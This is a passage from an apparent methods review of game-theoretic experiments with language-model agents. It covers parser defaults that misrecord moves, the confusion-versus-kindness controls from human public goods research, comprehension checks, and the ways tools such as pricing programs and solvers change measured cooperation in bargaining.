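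*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), an earlier paper by Ye's group, calls the defection default "conservative" because it keeps failed episodes in the data. The default is cautious when researchers are trying to show that models cooperate, but it favours their conclusion when they are trying to show that a certain prompt makes models defect.

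Han and colleagues argue that their default can only lower measured cooperation. That is true of the unreadable move itself, but it may not be true of later moves, which depend on how the players react. For instance, if two agents both return to cooperation after a round of mutual defection, a falsely recorded defection could lead them to cooperate sooner.

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) ran a tournament of card games with betting and substituted a random legal move when its parser could not read a model's move, even after trying to repair small formatting errors. Seven of the 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, never needed a substitute, and the highest rate was 0.33% of moves, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Llama 3.3 70B also needed none in 25,945 moves but came last by a wide margin, so a model can follow the format and still play badly.

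Other studies leave out failed replies. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) excludes any trial in which the parser can't read the reply, and reports that this affected fewer than 1% of trials for every model and game.

Exclusion was a bigger problem for older models. *GTBench* (2024) counted only matches in which every move was legal. With prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, Llama-2-70b completed 69% of its negotiation matches, so it took about 72 attempts to get 50 that counted. Without such prompts, it completed them all. The counted matches show how the model bargains when it follows the rules, which may not be how it bargains in general.

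Failure rates are now often below 1% when a capable model only has to pick from a short list of options, but they can still be high for small models or complicated rules. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), which tests moves in the board game Ludo, the rate of illegal moves ranged from under 1% for the best models to about 40% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

### Two agents that copy each other

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same two players play several rounds and can see what happened in earlier ones. In Ye and colleagues' version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

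Suppose both agents play tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other's last recorded move. Each reply has an independent 5% chance of being unreadable, and the software records every unreadable reply as a defection.

While the record shows only cooperation, both agents keep cooperating. The chance that at least one reply fails in a given round is

1 − 0.95² = 0.0975

so the first false defection comes after 1/0.0975 ≈ 10.3 rounds on average.

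Usually only one reply fails. If B's fails, A copies the defection in the next round while B copies A's cooperation. They keep swapping moves after that, so in each round one agent tries to cooperate and the other defects. If the reply of the agent trying to cooperate fails, the record shows two defections. This has a 5% chance of happening each round, so it takes another 1/0.05 = 20 rounds on average.

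After that, both agents copy a defection every time. An unreadable reply also counts as a defection, so nothing can restore cooperation.

In a few cases, both replies fail in the same round and the agents skip the alternating stage. The chance that this is how the trouble starts is 0.05²/0.0975, or about 2.6%. The average time until permanent mutual defection is therefore

10.3 + 0.974 × 20 ≈ 29.7 rounds

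By then, each agent's payoff has fallen from 3 points a round to 1. Neither agent started the defection, because each chose to defect only when copying the other.

Many experiments last only ten rounds, but the effect is already large by then. A is recorded as cooperating in round 3 only if the harness could read A's reply in round 3, B's in round 2 and A's in round 1. The chance that an agent is recorded as cooperating in round t is 0.95^t. This falls from 95% in the first round to 60% in the tenth and averages 76% over the ten, so a 5% failure rate lowers measured cooperation by 24 percentage points.

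Less forgiving agents would do worse. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 kept defecting after its partner had defected once, even when told that the partner would cooperate from then on. Between two such agents, the first unreadable reply recorded as a defection would soon end cooperation for good. People forgive more readily when they know that others can make mistakes, so a harness could help by showing the partner "no readable reply" instead of "defect".

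#### Could unreadable replies explain the published results?

Han and colleagues found that multiplying every payoff by the same number, which leaves the incentives unchanged, could shift cooperation by up to 63.6 percentage points. As a rough check, the same formula shows that two agents playing tit for tat would still cooperate 90% of the time on average over ten rounds if 2% of replies were unreadable. Defaults are therefore a weak explanation for the largest shift, unless nearly all of them fell in a few conditions.

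Ye and colleagues gave two GPT-5.2 agents the same persona, written either as prose or as a bulleted list. The agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose and 23.0% with the list. The software records a defection whenever it cannot read a reply, so at most 1.8% of replies to the prose version can have been unreadable. If the agents were playing tit-for-tat, the software would have to fail to read about 30% of replies to the list for unreadable replies alone to lower cooperation to 23%. That seems unlikely when the reply is a choice between two words, so most of the change probably came from GPT-5.2's own choices.

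#### What a cooperative default would hide

If the harness instead records unreadable replies as cooperation, two agents that start by defecting and then copy each other would reach permanent mutual cooperation after about 30 rounds, although neither ever decided to make peace. A random default doesn't avoid the problem, because it sometimes starts a feud and sometimes ends one. The record then drifts toward 50% cooperation whatever the agents did at first.

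Counting unreadable replies as cooperation is most misleading when those replies are the ones that contain defections. For example, an agent might cooperate in one line but write a long justification whenever it decides to defect. If 40% of those justifications run past the length limit, the software records 40% of the agent's defections as cooperation, and a researcher sees only the other 60%.

### How much does the parser matter?

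The largest measured effects of parsing come from tests other than social dilemmas. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) scored the same set of answers to 1,319 school maths problems with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in each reply gave 90.4% accuracy, while a looser search for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.6%. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) reports that the choice of rule can change which model ranks higher. A parser that picks out the wrong number doesn't trigger a default, so a default rate of zero doesn't prove that the harness read the replies correctly.

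An apparent improvement can also come mostly from better formatting. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), one method of rewriting prompts raised a model's score by 6.1 points, but the gain shrank to 1.5 points when a language model extracted the answers that the original parser had missed. Similarly, in a cooperation study that counts unreadable replies as defection, a prompt that seems to make agents kinder may only make their replies easier to parse.

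Other studies found little effect. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) reports similar results with strict and tolerant extraction. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026), a Llama model gave invalid replies in 14.0% of cases when it had to answer in codes and 8.2% when it could answer in words, yet a more tolerant parser barely changed the main estimates. These results are only limited reassurance about repeated games, where one misread move affects later rounds, because a misread answer in tests like these doesn't affect the next question.

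The required format can also change which move an agent makes. Xie and colleagues had GPT-5.4 play as the hider, gaining or losing a point in each of 50 rounds. When it had to describe the opponent's strategy and predict the opponent's next action before choosing, it earned 9 points more per match than when it gave only its choice. Its score showed no clear change when it played as the seeker. The longer format requires extra reasoning as well as a different layout, so either could explain the gain.

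### What should a paper publish?

With the raw replies, other researchers can run a second parser and count how often its results differ from the first parser's. This finds errors but can't repair the game, because if the new parser reads "cooperate" where the old one entered "defect", the partner still responded to a defection. When Xie and colleagues found that an old parser had spoiled some of their Gemma 4 results, they ran new matches instead of rescoring the old ones.

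A paper should also give default rates for each model and condition, because an overall rate of 2% across five languages could mean 10% in one language and none in the others. Tit-for-tat players would then average 59% recorded cooperation over ten rounds in that language and 100% in the rest, which would look like a cultural difference. The paper should count truncated replies, format errors, illegal moves, timeouts and refusals separately, because a combined count is hard to interpret, as with the critical violations in TERMS-Bench.

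Finally, a paper should report its results both with and without the affected games. Removing only the unreadable move isn't enough, because any retaliation that follows stays in the data. But removing every affected game can discard much of the data. If 5% of moves fail, only 36% of ten-round games between two agents have no failures (0.95²⁰), and those may be the games that the models found easiest. Keeping each game up to its first default preserves more of the data.

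Dealing with software errors can take little work when few games are affected. Shadarevian and colleagues found two bugs during their tournament, one of which could turn a legal answer into a random move. They replayed 45 affected matches and kept 58 that they couldn't replay. Leaving out the pairs of games that contained those 58 changed no model's rating by more than about 0.01 chips per game, while the best and worst models were about three chips apart.

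## How can a study check that the players understood the game?

A harness can record every move correctly without showing whether the player understood the game. Economists ran into this problem with human players decades ago, mostly in the public goods game. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, used a version in which five people each get 60 tokens a round. A token that a player keeps earns them one cent, while a token put into the group fund earns each of the five players half a cent. Each player earns 60 cents a round if everyone keeps all their tokens, and $1.50 if everyone contributes them all.

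Giving a token costs the giver half a cent whatever the others do, so a player who only wants money should give nothing. People typically start by giving about half of their tokens. This may reflect confusion rather than kindness, because nobody can give less than nothing, and a selfish player who misunderstands the game can therefore only err by giving too much.

In a commons game, the best catch is somewhere in the middle of the range. Confused players can take too little or too much, and those who take too much look greedy. The economists' methods apply to both kinds of game, because each removes a motive and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

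### Taking away the reasons to be kind

Andreoni removed the motive for kindness by changing how he paid people. In his "Rank" condition, the player with the highest earnings in the group of five got 95 cents for the round, the next got 87 cents, and so on down to 65 cents. The total was fixed, so contributing could no longer make the group richer. Contributing nothing was still the best way to earn more than the others, so anyone who kept contributing had probably misunderstood the game.

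Seeing their rank might itself make people more competitive, so a third condition, "RegRank", showed players their rank but paid them their ordinary earnings. Forty people played ten rounds in each condition, and the groups changed every round so that nobody could build a reputation.

| Condition | Tokens given, average of ten rounds | Players who gave something |
|---|---|---|
| Regular game | 44.1% | 72.3% |
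| RegRank (rank shown, ordinary pay) | 22.8% | 56.8% |
| Rank (paid by rank) | 12.6% | 25.5% |

Andreoni counted the 25.5% who still gave under Rank as confused, and attributed the gap between RegRank and Rank to kindness. The gap between the regular game and RegRank could reflect either. Averaged over the rounds, confusion accounted for 33% of the decisions to give and kindness for 43%, while 23% remained unclear. Confusion's share fell from 81% in the first round to 14% in the last.

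These figures may overstate confusion. Paying by rank makes the rules harder to follow, and some people may be kind even when it makes no sense for the group. The method counts a player as confused who, in the Rank condition, gave nothing for the first half of the game and then gave everything away to "give others a chance".

Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, compared games with and without other people. In one condition, four people played together, each with 50 tokens a round. In the other, one person played with three computers. The instructions made clear that the partners were computers and that their contributions were already fixed, and the player saw the computers' total contribution before each choice. Contributing therefore cost the player money and helped no one else.

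People gave 52.8% of their tokens when playing with people and 28.6% when playing with computers. If confused players give equally in both conditions, as Houser and Kurzban assume, confusion accounts for 54% of the contributions in the ordinary game (28.6/52.8). Between the first round and the last, giving fell from 46% to 14% of tokens with computers and from 62% to 51% with people. By the same calculation, confusion's share dropped from about 74% to 27%, which agrees fairly well with Andreoni's result that most misunderstanding comes early.

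Announcing the computers' contributions may have made the incentives clearer than in the ordinary game, which would hide some confusion. Players who understood the game might also have given tokens to avoid looking greedy to the experimenter, or because they didn't believe that their partners were computers, which would make confusion look more common than it was.

Houser and Kurzban conclude that fading confusion can explain the whole decline in giving over the ten rounds. In a comment on their paper, Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008) found a smaller role for it. They kept people confused by withholding the information needed to understand the game, and watched how contributions changed. Learning while confused explained 41% of the change in the standard game, a figure they treat as a lower bound. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded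 conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, separated what 616 players learned about their partners' choices from what they learned about their own payoffs. They attribute the decline mainly to people learning to earn more for themselves.

#### The same people with both kinds of partner

Andreoni's study and Houser and Kurzban's study compared different groups of people. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) instead had the same 845 people fill in a table twice, once for human partners and once for computers that chose at random. In the table, they stated how much they would give for every possible average contribution by their partners. Before the computer version, they had to click a button confirming that they understood they were in a group with the computer only.

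In one experiment, participants gave computers 89% as much as they gave people, and 83% gave the computers something. Researchers use the term "conditional cooperators" for people who give more when others give more, and usually interpret this behavior as a sign of fairness. In this experiment, 65% of participants were conditional cooperators with both people and computers. Only 7% matched people's contributions and gave computers nothing, as a fair-minded person who understood the game should.

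Besides confusion, another explanation is that people may have a habit of reciprocity strong enough to carry over to partners who can't benefit. The paper points out that such a habit would also be a problem, since it could equally drive the behaviour towards strangers in a laboratory. The table may also suggest that the answer should vary from row to row. For 64 of the participants, the experimenters filled in every box with zero beforehand, and 70% of this group still changed some of the entries and paid the computers.

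The estimate of confusion is much higher here than in Houser and Kurzban's experiment. A likely reason is that people filled in each table only once, so they had no rounds in which to learn. Language-model agents are often in a similar position, because a new run usually starts with no memory of earlier ones. If models resemble people in this respect, first-round moves need the most checking.

#### Turning the mistakes around

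A study can also change how a player's mistakes affect others. In The Conversation's *Does behavioral economics show people are altruistic or just confused?* (2015), the biologist Max Burton-Chellew describes a game in which contributing to the group also earned the player the most money, so any mistake hurt both the player and the group. Players made mistakes just as often as in the usual game.

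Uncertainty explains why people gave in the usual game and also why they held back in this one, where kindness and self-interest both favour giving. If kindness were the reason they gave in the usual game, it is hard to see why they would hold back here. The reversed version of GovSim, where agents take out rubbish instead of catching fish, follows the same logic.

### A fishery with one owner

In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, Moxnes (1998) asked 83 people, most of them from the Norwegian fisheries sector, to manage the same simulated fish stock, one person at a time. Each had exclusive rights to the fish, so there were no rivals to distrust, outdo or exploit.

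The players still overinvested, ending on average with 60% more fishing capacity than they needed, and reduced the stock to 15% below its best level. In a real fishery with many boats, the same overcapacity would look like a race to catch the fish before others did. In an earlier experiment, *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource* (1996), Moxnes had people set reindeer quotas for a district where overgrazing had already depleted the lichen. All of them allowed too many reindeer. He attributes this largely to static thinking about a resource whose growth depends on how much of it is left.

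A sole owner may overfish out of impatience, but not to gain at another fisher's expense. So if an agent ruins a resource that only it owns, the failure can be explained without conflict. The result also gives an idea of how much overuse to expect without rivalry.

### Can a quiz show that players understand?

Many experiments ask people questions before the game, which seems simpler than changing the game. But Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) concluded in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* that the standard questions don't guarantee understanding. Their participants fell into the same types when playing with computers as people do when playing with one another, and those who misunderstood the game cooperated more. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* notes that about half of the players in such experiments were conditional cooperators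 when playing with computers, even though they had answered control questions.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, replied with two experiments that gave people more training. Participants couldn't start until they had answered every quiz question correctly. Wang and colleagues then asked them how much a player should give to earn the most if the others had given 30 units in total, and at most 4% got this wrong. People also gave more to human partners than to computers, and the researchers suggest that those who gave to computers were mainly following social norms.

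In the second experiment of *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024), participants also answered the 2016 study's question about whether the amount that earns a player the most in a round depends on what the others give. It doesn't, but 74% of participants got this wrong. Someone who understands the game should be able to answer both questions. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some players know the best choice for a given situation but also believe that their own choice can influence the others within the same round.

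Random guessers would get a yes-or-no question wrong about half the time, so guessing alone doesn't explain a 74% error rate. Most of these people seem to have shared the same wrong idea or read the question differently from how it was meant. The error rate in this one study was 4% or 74% depending on the question, so readers learn little from being told that participants "passed a comprehension check" unless the paper also prints the questions.

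More teaching may not help players understand the game. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, note that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with fewer questions, so their experiments can't show that the training reduced confusion. In *Is intuition really cooperative?*, 43.3% of online participants understood the dilemma after short instructions, but only 31.8% did after longer ones with numerical examples. An added tool raised the figure to 51.4%.

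Asking people whether they understood is even less informative. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8% said they hadn't fully understood the task, but people who are confident in a wrong idea won't report it. The paper also found that contributions weren't spread evenly over all possible amounts, as they would be if people chose at random, but confused people who share a wrong idea wouldn't choose evenly either.

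The best evidence against confusion comes from explaining the optimal strategies to players and checking whether their choices change. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* reports an experiment in which some participants were told which strategies maximise their own income and the group's. This information had no statistically significant effect on how much they gave. If they understood it, ignorance of which strategy would earn them the most can't be why they gave. But some may not have understood it, and a non-significant result can't rule out a modest effect.

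In the human experiments, people gave more to other people than to computers, sometimes much more, but they also gave computers a great deal. The share of giving that comes from confusion depends on the design and on how long people have played, so no general figure can be applied to other games, let alone to language models.

### The same controls for language models

All of these designs have equivalents for language-model agents, and some are easier to run. For example, an experimenter can ask a model as many questions as necessary.

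#### Questions about rules, payoffs and history

The following are some useful questions for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before (3 points each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the other player if only one defects).

| Subject | Question | Misunderstanding that a wrong answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Can you see your partner's move before you choose? | The agent thinks it can react within the round |
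| Payoffs | If you defect and your partner cooperates, what does each of you get? | It has mixed up the players or the moves |
| Incentives | If your partner's move is already fixed, which move earns you more this round? | It can look up payoffs but can't compare them |
| History | What did your partner do in round 4? | It has lost track of the game |

Answering the payoff question is close to copying from the prompt, so a model can pass it without understanding much. The incentive question resembles the one that most of Wang and colleagues' participants got wrong. Changing the numbers each time makes it harder to pass by remembering the textbook version of the game. The study also needs to compare the pass rate with chance, since a model that always answers "no" correctly answers half of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions.

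In *Nicer Than Humans*, an early example, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) asked Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 questions to test whether they understood the rules of the Prisoner's Dilemma and could read the record of past rounds. They also had the models play 100-round games against opponents that moved at random. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do. Without the test questions, readers could easily have attributed this cooperation to the models losing track of the opponent's defections.

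The ranking questions in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) come closer to testing incentives, as do GovSim's sub-skill tests.

#### One agent with the whole resource

Moxnes's design is easy to apply to GovSim. If one agent owns the lake of 100 tons, it can catch 50 tons a month, or 600 tons in a year, but only 100 tons if it empties the lake in the first month. Even an agent that expected only two months of fishing would catch more by waiting, since it could take 50 tons in the first month and all 100 in the second. An agent that empties its own lake in the first month has almost certainly misjudged the problem.

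If the agent keeps its own lake healthy but five copies of it ruin a shared one, it probably understands how the fish regrow. It could still have trouble dividing the catch, as GPT-4o-mini's agents may have had. To check this, the experimenter can let one agent set the catches for all five fishermen. If it does this well, distrust or selfishness becomes a better explanation for the collapse of the shared lake.

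#### New names for the moves

An agent may choose a move because of its name or its place in the list, and a study can check for this by swapping the labels. Suppose an agent picks A 80% of the time when A means cooperate. If the labels are swapped so that B means cooperate and the agent still picks A 80% of the time, its measured cooperation falls to 20%. If it instead picks B 80% of the time, its choice depends on the payoffs.

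Neutral labels make it less likely that a model repeats what it has read about a famous game. But replacing words like "defect" also removes their moral meaning. If cooperation drops when the labels become A and B, the agent may have been responding to that meaning, which is closer to disposition than to confusion. A study can avoid this problem by using neutral labels throughout and swapping which action each one names.

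#### Programmed partners

Houser and Kurzban's experiment paired people with computers, so nobody else could benefit from their cooperation. To reproduce this with a language model, a study would have to tell it that a program makes the other player's moves and that nobody receives that player's points. Telling it only that its partner is a computer isn't enough, because another language model is a computer too. If the agent cooperates as much as it did without the full instruction, concern for the other player is a weak explanation. A habit or a misunderstanding is more likely, though the agent may also disbelieve the instruction.

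A programmed partner can also make cooperation the selfish choice. Suppose the instructions tell the agent that it will play ten rounds against a program that plays tit for tat. Cooperating every time earns 30 points, cooperating nine times and then defecting earns 32, and defecting every time earns 14 (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine). A competent, selfish agent would therefore defect only in the last round. An agent that defects from the start has chosen badly even by selfish standards, so it probably failed to work out the consequences or didn't believe the description of its partner.

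### When does a comprehension check mislead?

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* found that models don't always use what they know when they play. A correct answer to a question about the game therefore shows only that the agent had the knowledge available when asked. A wrong answer is more informative because it shows that the agent lacked something it needed.

Asking players comprehension questions during a game can also improve their play. GPT-5.4 did better as the hider in Xie and colleagues' game when it first had to describe and predict its opponent's behavior. Those instructions resemble a comprehension check on the history of play. An experimenter who asks such questions during the game may therefore measure a more careful agent than the one people will use.

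Asking players afterwards has the opposite weakness, because they learn as they play. Andreoni gave his participants a questionnaire after the tenth round, and only two of the 40 in each condition answered incorrectly. Yet 65% of the Rank players had given something in the first round, even though doing so made little sense. He also suspects that the questionnaire cleared up one player's confusion. With a language model, researchers can avoid both problems by questioning a copy of the conversation, as with forgotten promises.

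#### What to do with the players who fail

Leaving out every player who fails a check can discard a lot of data. Strømland and colleagues cite an experiment with 2,042 people in which about 40% answered a comprehension question incorrectly. *The Impact of Praise on Cooperative Behavior in Three-Player Public Goods Games* reports dropping a plan to exclude anyone who failed, after a large portion of participants did not fully understand the rules. Understanding was also related to how much people gave at first and how much their giving changed, so excluding those who failed would have changed the result.

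Suppose a model plays 100 games. It passes the comprehension check in 70 of them and defects in 14 of those (20%). It fails the check in the other 30 and defects in 18 of those (60%). Its overall defection rate is 32%, which falls to 20% if the study excludes the games in which the model failed the check.

The lower number, 20%, seems to be a better measure of disposition, but the excluded games may differ in more than whether the model understood them. If the model tends to fail the check after long quarrels, which are harder to follow, excluding games with failed checks removes those in which its partner provoked it most. The model might have defected in many of those even if it had understood the game perfectly, and 20% would then be too low.

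Comparisons between models have a similar problem. If only the larger models pass, they may also have had more training in being considerate, and their cooperation would then reflect both that training and their understanding of the game. As with unreadable replies, a paper can at least report the results with and without the players that failed, and break down the pass rate. The overall 32% is more useful to someone deciding whether to deploy the system, since nobody will exclude the games it misunderstands once it is in use.

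### Separating noise from selfishness by changing the payoffs

Players who understand the rules may still choose inconsistently. Economists have models for this. Goeree, Laury and colleagues (2002), for example, estimated how much individual players cared about others' earnings in public goods experiments, where confusion and error are also plausible influences. A simple version for one decision gives the chance of defecting as

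P(defect) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(g − 5a)))

Here g is what the agent gains by defecting and 5 is what the other player loses. The weight a is how much the agent cares about that loss, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as about its own points). The precision s is how reliably the agent picks the option it values more. At s = 0 it picks each option half the time, and at a high s it rarely picks the option it values less. Precision reflects every source of inconsistency, including the randomness in how a model generates text and occasional arithmetic errors.

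Suppose one agent is selfish and imprecise, with a = 0 and s = 0.2, and another is precise and partly caring, with a = 0.36 and s = 2. The second agent counts the other player's loss as 5 × 0.36 = 1.8 points.

| Gain from defecting (g) | Selfish and imprecise | Partly caring and precise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3% |
| 1 | 55% | 17% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 69% | 99% |

At a gain of 2, both agents defect 60% of the time, so repeating the game at that payoff would never tell them apart. At a gain of 4, the caring agent defects far more often, because 4 points outweigh the 1.8 it assigns to the other player's loss. An experimenter who tried only that payoff would conclude that the caring agent was more selfish.

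The reason appears when the formula is rewritten in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of defecting divided by the chance of cooperating:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = s(g − 5a) = sg − 5sa

This is a straight line in g with slope s. A single payoff gives one equation with two unknowns, so many combinations of precision and caring fit it. A second payoff gives the slope. For the selfish agent, the log-odds rise from 0.4 to 0.8 as g goes from 2 to 4, so s = 0.4/2 = 0.2. For the caring agent, they rise from 0.4 to 4.4, so s = 4/2 = 2. Substituting s into the equation for g = 2 gives a = 0 for the selfish agent and a = 0.36 for the caring one.

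Payoffs that make an agent defect nearly every time are a poor choice for this calculation, because going from 98 to 100 defections in 100 games raises the log-odds from about 3.9 to infinity. A gain of 1 is more useful, since the two rates, 55% and 17%, are far apart and neither is near 0% or 100%. A gain of 0 is also useful because, in this model, an agent that harms its partner half the time for no benefit is choosing at random, even though it looks hostile.

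The model also predicts that multiplying every payoff by ten will change behaviour, even though the payoffs stay in proportion. The selfish, imprecise agent would defect 98% of the time instead of 60%, because the same imprecision matters less when the differences between payoffs are larger. This could explain some of the effect of payoff size that Han and colleagues found, without any change in the language models' preferences.

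#### Habits and misread payoffs

Changing g isn't enough if the agent also favours one label. Suppose a precise agent doesn't care about the other player at all but tends to pick "A", which happens to mean cooperate. This adds a constant to the log-odds:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = s(g − 5a) + b

With s = 2, a = 0 and b = −3.6, this agent defects 60% of the time when the gain g is 2 and 99% of the time when g is 4. It defects as often as the partly caring agent at every value of g.

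Doubling the other player's loss from 5 to 10 distinguishes the two agents. At a gain of 2, the caring agent now defects 4% of the time, while the agent with the habit still defects 60% of the time. Swapping the labels instead, so that A means defect, also distinguishes them. The agent with the habit then defects nearly always, while the caring agent still defects 60% of the time.

None of these changes will reveal an agent that is consistently wrong about the payoffs. If the caring agent believes that defecting costs its partner no points, it will defect 98% of the time when the gain is 2, however much the partner actually loses. The formula would classify the agent as precise and selfish, but asking it "How many points does the other player lose if you defect?" would reveal the mistake.

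## What changes when tools take over calculation and record-keeping?

If an agent wrongly believes that defecting causes its partner no loss, an experimenter can correct the mistake by printing the partner's loss next to each move. If the agent then cooperates and nothing else has changed, the mistake helped cause the defection. The same reasoning applies to any tool that takes over a job the agent might be doing badly, such as adding up losses or remembering promises.

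The mistake was only part of the cause, because the agent also had to care about the partner's loss after learning of it. A selfish agent could read the same number and defect anyway.

It is hard to build a tool that changes nothing except what the agent is able to do.

| Tool | What the agent no longer has to do | What else the tool may change |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff calculator | Work out what each option earns | Which payoffs the agent pays attention to |
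| Simulator of the future stock | Work out how much will regrow | What the agent expects others to take |
| Offer optimiser | Search for good offers | How much the other side's gains count |
| List of legal moves | Check each move against the rules | Which moves are easiest to choose |
| Ledger of commitments | Remember who promised what | The cost to its reputation of breaking a promise, if others can see the ledger |
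| Strategy written once as code | Track the game and follow its plan every round | Its chance to change its mind during the game |

The Diplomacy harness's list of legal moves left out support for other players' units, which made selfish orders easier to write than helpful ones.

### A program that sets the price

In *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*, Xia, He and colleagues (2024) took pricing away from the model altogether. Their buyers haggled over 930 products whose price histories came from Amazon. The seller's cost was the product's lowest recorded price, and the buyer's budget was 80% of its highest. GPT-3.5 Turbo played the seller.

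Without help, almost every model lost money as a buyer, although the prompt told it to pay less than its budget. On average, the models' opening offers were between 81% and 100% of their budgets, which left little room to gain. Qwen-7B mistook itself for the seller in 99% of conversations. When a buyer overpays because it has confused its role, an observer could easily mistake the error for generosity.

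Xia and colleagues then let a program choose the buyer's price. In turn t of at most T turns, it offers

p = (0.5 + 0.5 · t/T) × budget

With a budget of $100 and ten turns, the program first offers $50 and raises its offer by $5 each turn. It accepts as soon as the seller asks for p or less. The model only writes the message that goes with each move, like the model that speaks for the programmed counterpart in *TERMS-Bench*.

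Xia and colleagues report that the program raised the deal rate from 26.67% to 88.88%. These figures match the results for Yi-34B-Chat but appear to use different denominators. The first is 248 deals out of all 930 negotiations, and the second is 799 deals out of the 899 that ended in the required format. With all 930 negotiations as the denominator for both, the deal rate rose from 26.7% to 85.9%.

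Some of the improvement came from better formatting. Negotiations that ended in the required format rose from 761 to 899 for Yi-34B-Chat, and from 47 to 890 for Phi-2, a small model not trained for conversation.

But the program also follows a different bargaining policy: it opens low, concedes every turn and never walks out early. That policy would close more deals for a buyer that can't add, and also for one that calculates perfectly but refuses to compromise, so the higher deal rate doesn't show why the original buyers failed. Their opening offers are better evidence. Yi-34B-Chat opened at 97% of its budget on average, which a greedy buyer would be unlikely to do.

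Many of the new deals were also bad ones. When the budget was no higher than the seller's cost, no price could benefit both sides. Yi-34B-Chat closed 5 of 39 such negotiations on its own and 33 of 44 with the program. The program never pays more than the budget, so any loss in these deals fell on the seller. Even when a good deal was possible, the buyer's average gain per deal was almost twice the gap between cost and budget, so the seller must sometimes have sold below cost in those negotiations too. Helping the buyer exposed a capability failure in the seller, but counting deals would make this failure look like better cooperation.

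*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) tested the same pricing program with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the seller. Five models played the buyer in two settings, one with a single product and one with several. In seven of the ten comparisons, the buyer scored lower with the program than with an ordinary prompt that asked it to reason before acting. Oh and colleagues attribute this to the program's rigid offers, which often led to long conversations and failed deals. The program's success in the first study evidently depended on the seller.

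Oh and colleagues' own tool is closer to a payoff calculator. It scores the buyer's plan, and the buyer uses the score to revise the plan. This worked better than both alternatives in all ten comparisons. The score combines the buyer's savings, the discount from the seller's opening price and how closely the purchase matches what the buyer wanted, with weights of about 1.01, 0.88 and 1.10. A buyer that gets exactly the product it wanted earns 1.10 points for the match, whatever the price. The buyer learns from the feedback what to value as well as how well it is doing, so better arithmetic can't explain all of the improvement. Oh and colleagues also used this score to judge the results, which favours the buyers that had seen it.

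### When better calculation makes an agent tougher

Kwon, Hae and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRA*, built a negotiator that uses a solver to find its offers. Two agents divide camping supplies that are worth different numbers of points to each. The model judges whether its partner is becoming greedier or more generous and chooses a setting λ between 0 and 1. The solver then looks for the division that maximises

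own points + (1 − λ) × partner's points

subject to a cap on the agent's own points, which the model also chooses.

Suppose one division gives the agent 24 points and its partner 14, while another gives them 22 and 20. With λ at 0.9, the first scores 25.4 and the second 24, so the solver selects the first. With λ at 0.3, they score 33.8 and 36, so it selects the second. The arithmetic is correct both times, but the lower λ gives the partner's points more weight. In the experiment, the model set λ to around 0.9 when the partner became greedier and around 0.3 when it became more generous.

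Kwon and colleagues compared their agent with a version that lacked this method of choosing offers:

| | With ASTRA | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's points when they agreed | 24.31 | 20.75 |
| Partner's points when they agreed | 14.50 | 16.83 |
| Negotiations the agent left | 16% | 4% |
| Agent's points, all negotiations | 21.22 | 20.12 |
| Partner's points, all negotiations | 12.98 | 16.36 |

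Over all negotiations, the agent gained 1.1 points and its partner lost 3.4. Better offers for the agent lowered the pair's combined score, and an observer comparing the two versions would probably call the one with the solver more hostile.

The comparison doesn't isolate the solver, because ASTRA also estimates whether the partner will accept and chooses among nine bargaining tactics. Changing the weights on those two steps varied the share of abandoned negotiations from 3% to 37%. The agent also has written rules for leaving, such as when its partner makes no concession for three turns. Against a partner that Kwon and colleagues had told to be greedy, it left 85% of negotiations. *ASTRA* is therefore weak evidence of how the model would bargain with only a calculator. A newer bargaining benchmark, *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), leaves agents with tools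 to future work.

A calculator might have helped the partner, which ran on GPT-4o with only a basic prompt. The partner sometimes asked for more items than there were. It also sometimes proposed terms worth less to itself than the offer it had just received, a mistake that looks like generosity.

#### Calculating an equilibrium

Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Game-theoretic LLM*, guided models through the calculation with a fixed sequence of steps, which they call a workflow. The model still does each step itself. In games where players move in turn, it starts from the last decision and works backwards.

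In one of their games, two countries can escalate a conflict. If the first country stays out, both get 0. If it escalates and the second backs down, the first gets 1 and the second gets −2. If the second escalates too, the first can back down, which gives it −2 and the second 1, or fight, which gives both −1. At the last step, the first country would fight, since −1 is better than −2. Expecting this, the second would rather escalate than back down, for the same reason. The first should therefore stay out and take 0.

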